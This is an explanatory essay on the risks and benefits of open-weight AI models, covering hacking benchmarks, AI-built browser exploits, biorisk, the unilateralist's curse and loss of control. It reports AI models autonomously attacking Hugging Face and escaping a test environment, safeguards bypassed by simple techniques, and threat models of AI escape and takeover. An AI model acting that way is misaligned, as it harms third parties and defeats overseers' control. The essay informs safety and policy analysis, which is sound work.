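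Anthropic, which collaborated on the research by Roland and colleagues, says the method may be a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But the largest model tested had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. The tests measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns such a network into an assistant or agent. Roland and colleagues also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with useful ones.

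### Could a developer remove the ability to do AI research?

AI research has that problem. Karpathy's agent changed code, tested it and kept the changes that helped, which is also how programmers speed up a slow program. A model that couldn't do this would be of little use for programming.

None of these experiments tried to remove the ability to do AI research, but the closest ones removed all or part of a model's programming ability. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an unlearning method that cut a model's score on a coding test to zero and was designed to preserve its mathematical ability. If the effect lasted, the loss of programming ability would stop a model from running improvement loops, but it would also remove one of the main reasons people download these models.

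More selective removal has had mixed results. Roland and colleagues successfully separated four subjects, including Lisp. Lisp is a favourable case because it is rare and looks unlike most other languages, so a developer can easily find it and keep it out of the shared training data. Code for AI research, by contrast, is mostly in Python and looks much like other scientific code. Proud and Fram struggled to weaken Perl or Bash without damaging the other, even though they are different languages.

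Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence because it is a large model that people use. Its hacking score more than doubled even though Moonshot had removed security material from the added training. AI research probably depends on general programming at least as much as hacking does, so filtering out material on AI research would probably leave most of a model's ability to do it intact.

A developer could still remove machine learning papers and textbooks from the training data. Filtering works best when it removes a whole field, and this would come closer to that. The model might then have worse ideas and judge results less well, but its owner could give it the papers to read. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, enough for dozens of papers. When experiments are scored automatically in a loop, the owner can also make up for poor ideas by running more of them. Karpathy's agent, for example,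 kept only about 20 of 700 changes.

Filtering would therefore do little to stop the small loops that people can already run at home. It might do more to weaken the research judgement needed to build a frontier model, but individuals lack the computing power to build one anyway.

Proud and Fram plan to try disrupting the links between the steps of a dangerous task, so that a model could do each step but not the whole sequence. This might work for a task with an unusual sequence of steps. An improvement loop repeats the ordinary cycle of changing code and testing it, so breaking that cycle would also break the coding agents that developers want to offer. Moonshot, for example, lists coding first among Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvements.

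## Misuse, attack and defence

People who want to misuse an open-weight model only have to run it, and perhaps remove its refusals. They don't need a self-improvement loop, let alone the means to build a successor at the frontier.

The security argument against release is that every attacker can download the same ability, including people a company hosting the model would have banned. Supporters of open release reply that every defender can download it too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that defenders can benefit. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and no provider can change or withdraw it. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried, on their own, to hack into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face used open-weight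 models to help fight off the attack.

Open release helps well-connected defenders less than others, because they often have something better already. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A downloadable model of similar strength adds little for those organisations and much more for anyone Anthropic would have turned away or overlooked. That group includes criminals, but also small software projects and security researchers whose legitimate requests set off a filter.

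### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026, AISI published its first measurement of the lag in hacking. It tested GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding flaws in programs, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Of the tasks, 18 needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suited an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

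AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
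| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall figure of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. The figure from its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell why GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going.

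The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Two further comparisons covered only narrow tasks that both models always solved. In one, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at 28 cents. For a criminal who tries thousands of poorly protected targets, that saving may matter more than having the best model.

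A real company would usually be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. Refusals were hardly an obstacle, since V4-Pro declined only a few tasks and AISI simply asked again.

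Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for the simulated network and for ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
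|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the table compares raw ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less help from the closed models than the table suggests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as more dependable than earlier open models over long attacks, though it solved nothing in the hardest set.

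Open models are far behind on these tests, despite lagging by only a few months, because the frontier had just jumped. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026 with some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had ever seen. AISI cautioned that its figure could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those gains.

By August, one had come close. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which it had trained partly by letting the model practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also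 assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November, and AISI found it comparable to a restricted Anthropic model from June.

Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with four months in general ability. Lyptus Research put the lag between open and closed models in hacking at 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The length of hacking task that the best models can complete has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so on these figures an open model can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

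Distillation may explain the longer lag in hacking. The Decoder suggests that Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so models trained on Claude's answers gain little of that skill. This is a guess about Kimi K3, whose training data Moonshot keeps private. If it's right, filters on closed models slow the spread of hacking ability to open ones, but only until a developer gets its own model to practise hacking, as Z.ai did.

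### From a published fix to a working attack

When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, the fix often appears in the public code before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, anyone who studies the change can work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Attackers used to need a lot of time and rare skills to do this.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, up to 48 hours to attack each of six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The model could use only information available when each version came out. It succeeded against all six, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each time, it produced a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor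 clicking on anything. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

A newcomer could not have done this for $1,000. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, much of it on preliminary tests and a realistic environment for the model. But that money produced software and instructions, which a criminal group could build once and share. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on another flaw, which nobody had published. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. The researchers also failed to break into Chrome after spending about as much on it as on Firefox.

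A closed model had already done something similar. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from a set of 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. The longest of those took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, but by October a model that anybody can download could do similar work. Epoch AI described its work as a security exercise, but its requests otherwise looked just like an attacker's, and no company hosting GLM-5.3 refused them.

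Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. If a fix sits in public code for a week before the update ships, and an attacker needs two days to exploit it, users are exposed for five days, plus however long they take to install the update. Slowing the attacker by a day would help a little, but publishing the fix and the update on the same day would remove most of the exposure.

Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, to move them from test versions to the main release faster, and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This gives less protection once a model can reconstruct the flaw from the code.

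Patching is harder for organisations than for someone updating a browser. They often have to test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require taking a service offline. Most attacks already exploit known flaws that companies haven't patched, as Axios notes. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026*, gives two cases in which attackers were using a flaw soon after its disclosure, about 10 hours later in one and about 20 hours later in the other.

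### The attacks of autumn 2026

A security consultant says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June 2026 how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. By autumn, officials could see AI's effects on actual attacks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security tests, running it on cheap open models or on access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Such agents search more thoroughly than people, learn at once from failures and cost little to run in large numbers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach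 at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. Some of the attacks the NCSC described knocked services offline, and others gave intruders access they could use later, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

The NCSC judged that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. None of the weaknesses were new. The agents found flaws such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, which might once have gone unnoticed for years.

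Three weeks earlier, officials had said they had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the huge number of flaws AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two reports are consistent if attackers have mostly used AI against old, neglected weaknesses. Attacks like the one on Firefox would then be still to come.

The NCSC's judgement offers limited reassurance because it covers only attacks that the agency has noticed. Current tools are easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. Good practice also wouldn't have protected a Firefox user in Epoch AI's test. Someone who installed every update on the day it came out was still vulnerable, and only Mozilla could have closed that gap.

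Keeping weights private would not have prevented all of the autumn's attacks, because some of the attackers used closed models through resellers. But companies can at least close such accounts when they find them.

NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that AI can do much for defenders, but that they can't use it in the same way as attackers. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server causes the kind of disruption an attacker wants. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

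### Using the lag to prepare

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and repair flaws that attackers will soon be able to find with open ones. A fix protects a machine only once it's installed there. If finding the flaws takes one month, writing and testing the fixes two, and installing them everywhere three, defenders need six months. With a four-month lag, they would finish two months late.

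In April, Firefox's developers used their head start to fix, in one release, 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had helped them find. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026), "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month that autumn.

Yet GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox that came out months after that effort. A head start lets defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but programmers keep introducing new ones, and attackers can learn where to look from every published fix. Even after clearing the backlog, defenders have to act faster than attackers on each new flaw and fix for as long as people use the software.

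The head start also belongs only to those with access. A hospital outside Project Glasswing mostly has to wait for its suppliers to issue fixes. In the meantime it can remove forgotten keys, protect exposed interfaces and practise installing updates quickly, which would stop most of what the NCSC has seen. Schneier on Security's October 2025 essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* suggests that organisations could go further and use AI agents to find and patch flaws in their suppliers' products without waiting for an official fix. Open-weight models would suit that job well, since an organisation could use them on confidential systems, but a hasty patch can break the system it is meant to protect.

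The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* favours a longer lag, ideally one to two years. It suggests that if open models catch up, developers should have to let defenders work with a new model before publishing its weights. Z.ai did a limited version of this voluntarily with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company offered the model to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights because of the hacking risk. The weights were public before the end of August, so those partners had weeks at most, and even a well-organised repair effort can take months.

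### Why biology may be harder to defend

A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei worries that biological attacks would be much harder to defend against. He says capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus that could cause a pandemic into a weapon, using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore rejects the assumption that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite at least as likely.

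Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. US regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most people took much longer. Open models now trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. If the lag in biology is similar, there would not be enough time to develop a vaccine between a dangerous capability appearing in the best closed model and open models matching it, and nobody could begin one without knowing which virus to expect. Governments could prepare masks, better ventilation and disease monitoring in advance, because these work against many pathogens, but that would take years.

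The evidence that a biological attack would be quick is weaker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems that come up in experiments. Open models aren't far behind on this kind of test, and gpt-oss-120b scored just below o3. But these tests measure only how well a model advises. GLM-5.3 carried out the whole Firefox attack itself, whereas a biological attacker would still have to get hold of materials and do delicate work by hand, and good scores don't establish how much a model would help an unskilled person do that. Amodei presents the danger as a concern that testing should settle, and asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

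### Would a smaller attack come first?

The blogger Scott Alexander expects some warning before a catastrophe. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he observes that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one, and the list leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. Classic agents such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum don't scale up to mass killing. Alexander argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. Governments would then react long before anyone could wipe out a town.

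The median death toll is a poor guide to this kind of risk. If 99 attacks out of 100 killed nobody and the other killed a million people, the median would be zero, but the average would be 10,000 deaths per attack. If past attackers failed for lack of skill, a capable model might supply some of it. Still, the record shows that very few people try to kill large numbers of people, and that wanting to do so has seldom been enough to succeed.

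Alexander acknowledges that the warning might never come. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the point when AI helps a little and the point when it helps enormously. A simple model shows how much this depends on the numbers. If attempts occur independently at an average of n a year, and the interval lasts t years, then

chance of no attempt in the interval = e^(−n × t)

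| Average attempts per year | Interval of 1 year | Interval of 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 61% | 14% |
| Two a year | 14% | less than 0.1% |

These rates are only illustrations. Alexander thinks AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would move the world from the upper row towards the lower one. The interval could also be long. If effectiveness doubled every 5.7 months, as the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has, going from a twofold to a thousandfold improvement would take a little over four years.

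But attacks may not become deadlier gradually. A terrorist who switched from anthrax to a contagious virus would skip most of the range between two deaths and two thousand. An early attempt would also be a warning about AI only if investigators learned that a model had helped, and they would have no company records to check if the attacker had run it at home.

Alexander adds that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention. So far, hacking has followed the gradual course he describes: officials saw attacks multiply in autumn 2026 without a catastrophe. But any new hacking technique soon shows up in the statistics because hacking is so common, and biological attacks are far too rare for that.

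An early attack is also less useful as a warning in biology than in cybersecurity. Companies can repair their systems within weeks of a wave of hacking. If governments waited for a first biological attack before banning further releases, copies of the model the attacker used would still be on other people's computers, and developing a vaccine would take many months.

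## Many independent developers and the risk of losing control

An improvement loop could cause a disaster without anyone intending harm. An owner who checks only the loop's score could end up with a capable system pursuing a goal nobody chose. Losing control means people can no longer correct the system or shut it down.

The worry about losing control concerns loops in which capable models build their successors. The small loops people run at home are far from that, because a GPT-2-level model can do very little on its own. Anthropic warns that when models build their successors, the rare misbehaviour seen today could compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. If a model misbehaves in one action out of 10,000 and the rate doubles with each generation, then after ten generations it misbehaves in about one action out of ten. A developer who tests every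 generation would probably notice the rise early, but one who switches off the permission checks and leaves the loop running might not.

### The chance that at least one operator fails

If each of n operators independently has a yearly chance p of causing a disaster, then

chance of at least one disaster in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Operators | p = 0.1% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
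| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 10% |

Nobody knows the real value of p, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows. Adding years has the same effect as adding operators, so ten operators running for ten years face the same total risk as a hundred running for one year.

The formula holds only if the operators' failures are independent, but many operators would use the same downloaded model and agent software. If a single flaw accounted for all the risk, the chance of any disaster among 1,000 operators would be close to 0.1%, not 63%. If the flaw did cause a failure, though, many systems would fail together. The formula also counts any failure as a disaster for everyone. A series of small accidents would be less harmful and might frighten other operators into taking more care, which would lower p.

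Limits on computing power reduce p for most people. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 operators have enough computing power to run a 0.1% risk, and that the risk for each of the other 990 is a thousand times smaller. The total risk is then about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the ten. But this protection depends on p falling faster than n rises. A million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, would bring the total back to 63%.

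Even the best-equipped companies have accidents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. This was separate from its models' attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI announced the next day. The programmer who blogs as antirez argued that month that the first serious accident will very probably happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model. Open models come out after testing, and after similar closed models have been on sale for a while. Antirez worries more about leaks. A closed model's weights fill only a few terabytes, so one employee with access could leak them and increase the number of operators from ten to thousands.

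### The most optimistic developer decides

A similar calculation applies to the decision to release a model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who could each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the world, but each must estimate the action's value, and each estimate contains a random error. If each person acts whenever their own estimate is positive, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

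Suppose the true value of the action is −1, so it is harmful, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them does is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. This happens even though none of them is selfish or biased towards acting, because the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Only one landowner, Thomas Austin, had to do it to start a plague that ruined large areas of farmland, and he thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

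Publishing weights closely resembles this situation, because a developer can't undo it and one release is enough. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 forum post, points out that other companies' restraint makes little difference once the public has even one powerful open model. One difference is that developers see many of the same test results, so their errors overlap and twenty companies aren't twenty independent chances of a mistake. Another is that developers gain customers and prestige from a release, which the theoretical model leaves out and which probably pushes their estimates upwards.

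A developer who knows about the curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate before acting. If the values of possible actions are spread around zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four developers, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone releases a model with a true value of −1 from about 50% to 9%. A model with a true value of +1 would still be released 94% of the time, because it also takes only one developer to release a good model.

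*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in all decision-makers, since rational ones can allow for it. That is correct, and Bostrom and colleagues make the same point. But to allow for it, a developer would need to know roughly how many others could release a similar model and trust them to be just as cautious. Where that is unrealistic, Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, holding a vote or deferring to existing law. National laws still leave the same problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

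*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the practical lesson, because history has many mavericks who were right when their peers would have stopped them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss one themselves, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some unilateral action did them good. A company also can't take back open weights that it wrongly published, whereas if it wrongly holds a model back, it loses some time but can still publish later.

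### When nobody can afford to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three who described the curse, has also raised concerns about openness that do not depend on anyone misjudging a release. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that if everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so the race between them becomes closer. In a close race, a leading team that needs six more months to make its working system safe would lose its lead by doing that work. It would also lose its lead if the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

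Scott Alexander described the same danger in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) as a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr. Good publishes the designs before the tests are finished, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the least careful person decides for everyone when it starts running. Alexander was responding to the founders of OpenAI, who had just promised to share their work freely. Sam Altman expected that many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Alexander thought this could work if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but not if a system could go from animal-level to superhuman ability within weeks.

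If we apply current lags to Bostrom's example, a leader stops for six months while its closest follower, four months behind, keeps its pace and ends the pause two months ahead. Anthropic says it would probably slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious catch up. Verification would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

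Releasing a model's weights probably narrows the gap between competing AI developers less than the openness Bostrom described, which was publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. Someone who downloads a model gets the result of the research, but not the training data or the record of failed attempts.

Bostrom also suggested that openness could help someone working alone. If every developer has to make all the discoveries itself, a large team has a disproportionate advantage. But if all the earlier work is public and only one idea is missing, a group's chance of finding it is roughly proportional to its size, so a "guy in a garage" could get lucky. That person would still need enough computing power to use the idea. If hardware is the bottleneck, openness favours whoever already owns the most computers.

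In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that some future technology may make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He considers it an open question whether any such technology exists. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, some would have used it. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The need for computing power currently limits self-improvement in a similar way. If a home computer became powerful enough for self-improvement, AI would look more like the imaginary bomb.

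In the imaginary case, most people who cause destruction do so deliberately. Bostrom treats accidents separately, and distinguishes those caused by bad luck from those caused by competitive pressure. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Better research can prevent that kind of error, and an operator who doesn't want a disaster has good reason to use it. Competitive pressure is harder to remove. Bostrom imagines the wartime bomb-makers finding a 1% chance that their weapon would ignite the atmosphere, and needing ten years to settle the matter. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. With more research they could only have learned the size of the risk, so avoiding it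 would have required an agreement with their rivals.

### Would the leaders have time to respond?

Alexander is now neutral on open weights and thinks the risk of an open model taking over is limited. In the August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, he says that nobody yet knows how to align AI, or make it reliably pursue what people intend, so hobbyists would not be undermining a solution the companies already had. If the companies did find a solution, they would be about six months ahead of the best open model and could use that time to warn everyone and prepare. After that, he expects the balance between attack and defence to favour people with aligned AI.

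*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* disputes an earlier version of this view, which its author had found common among researchers in 2024. A company might not report a dangerous result. Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as serious evidence that a model is escaping control, so a warning might not persuade anyone. Other companies might keep publishing weights anyway, and governments would need to pass and enforce worldwide rules in less than a year. The post was right that companies had promised very little. OpenAI did disclose both of its July accidents, but one had damaged another company and would have been hard to hide. A worrying internal test result would be much easier to hide.

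An AI safety researcher replying to the post argues that some aligned systems are much better than none, because they could resist attacks from misaligned systems and compete with them for resources and in research. That advantage is plausible if the aligned systems are stronger and have far more computing power. It would be weaker in a field such as biology, where an attack may be much quicker than the defence.

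*Some thoughts on open-source AI* expresses doubt that a misaligned open model would gain much power by copying itself across the internet, and more concern about AI that influential institutions have chosen to use. The amount of hardware that the largest models need supports this doubt. A copy of Kimi K3 needs the memory of 44 gaming cards, so it would have to run mostly on servers that their owners could switch off. A model skilled enough at hacking might keep finding new servers, but it would have to avoid being noticed.

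### Can people improve an open model?

Alexander's other reason for worrying less is that people with an open model can use it but "not improve upon it". He explains that in 2016 he and other critics of OpenAI expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with a copy operate as a frontier laboratory. They did not foresee how much computing power training would take.

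Owners retrain open models all the time, and AI agents have begun to do it for them, so the claim is false if taken literally. Import AI (2026) describes PostTrainBench, a test of how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model's performance. Locus, a research agent from the startup Intology, scored 44.7%, more than any of the leading companies' agents. It also beat the human baseline, but only with a huge amount of computing power.

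People can also improve an open model long after its release. A comment under *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* cites Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta published in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone with modest resources could turn it into a model that reasons at length by training it on only about 1,000 worked examples. Nobody could have done this at its release because those examples did not exist yet.

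Alexander's argument needs a narrower claim, that people with an open model can't use it to build better and better successors. This is currently true for individuals, since one gaming card would need tens of thousands of years to match a frontier training run. The claim is less secure for organisations, because a company that can spend $80 million on graphics cards could attempt a run of that size, and an open model would give it capable AI researchers that no outside company could monitor or cut off. So for now, the operators who matter in the sum are probably the companies and governments with that kind of money, and there are far fewer of them than people who download models.

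The claim could become false if someone found a method that needs much less computing power, or if retraining alone could make an existing model dangerous. Suppose ten companies each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and 10,000 individuals have none, so the combined yearly chance is 1%. If a new method gave each individual a 0.01% yearly chance, the combined chance would rise to 64%. Restricting new releases after that would achieve little.

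The leading companies would still be far ahead of independent developers. That lead would contain a home-built system if it could do serious harm only by outcompeting stronger ones. But if the system could do irreversible harm once it reached a certain level of ability, even when other systems were stronger, the lead would help only insofar as the companies had used the time to prepare defences.

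### One system far ahead, or many of similar strength

If one developer is far ahead, it can stop to repair any fault it notices, or run a slower but safer system for a while. A fault it doesn't notice is more dangerous, because no other system is strong enough to restrain the leader's system. A system more capable than its makers might also resist repair. This arrangement is therefore safe only if the leader gets alignment right, or discovers its mistakes before the system is too powerful to correct.

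If one of many similarly strong AI systems goes wrong, the others may be able to contain it, and every developer can learn from the accident. But no developer can easily pause to fix its own system while the others continue. Safety then depends on most of the systems being aligned, on systems failing for different reasons, and on defence being feasible.

Suppose each system has the same independent chance of being misaligned. The table compares a single leader with five equal systems under two assumptions, first that misaligned systems win only if they are in the majority, and then that a single misaligned system is enough to cause a disaster.

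| Chance that each system is misaligned | Disaster with one leader | Disaster with five, if a majority must fail | Disaster with five, if one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 99% |

Having many systems makes the world much safer if alignment usually works and the good systems can contain the bad ones. If alignment fails more often than not, most systems are likely to be misaligned, and having many of them makes the world less safe. If attack is much easier than defence, a single leader is safer in both rows. Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain the bad ones corresponds to the 0.9% figure. Alexander's remark that nobody knows how to align AI is a reason to doubt that the upper row applies.

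Most of the benefit would disappear if the systems tended to fail together. If all five shared the same fault, the chance of disaster would be 10% or 60%, the same as with one leader. Bostrom warned that openness could cause this, because developers would build on the same code instead of inventing their own. Many of today's open models are modified copies of a few originals, so a thousand of them may include only a handful of independent attempts at alignment.

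Bostrom also doubts that a balance between AIs would necessarily protect people. Competition among members of our own species did not protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. Simple trading programs have crashed markets by reacting to one another, and more capable systems could interact in ways that are harder to foresee. Even a balance that did protect people might not last.

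Openness helps outsiders find shared faults. Bostrom thinks their help could be especially valuable for safety, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. But old copies of an open model would still have those faults.

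## Concentration of power and the case for open release

Supporters of open release think closed models are themselves a danger, because they leave everyone else dependent on a few companies and on the governments that can give those companies orders. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes the case more recently. It mixes several arguments, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

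### Five arguments and their evidence

The argument about power is that a company or state far enough ahead in AI could make its lead permanent and impose its will on everyone else. Anthropic has told investors how a lead might keep growing. *Anthropic's IPO roadshow video* (Willison, 2026) transcribes co-founder Tom Brown saying that each compute multiplier the company discovers adds to the effect of earlier ones, and that Claude will eventually find them by itself, faster and faster. That was a sales pitch, and no company or state has yet had a decisive advantage, so the argument rests on a forecast.

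Smaller struggles over control have already happened. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, cites this dispute and expects that no private company will keep sole control of such a powerful technology. He thinks governments will want either to control it themselves or to have it open, and he considers open much safer. But Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it alone held the weights. If Claude had been an open model, the military could have used it for surveillance without asking anyone.

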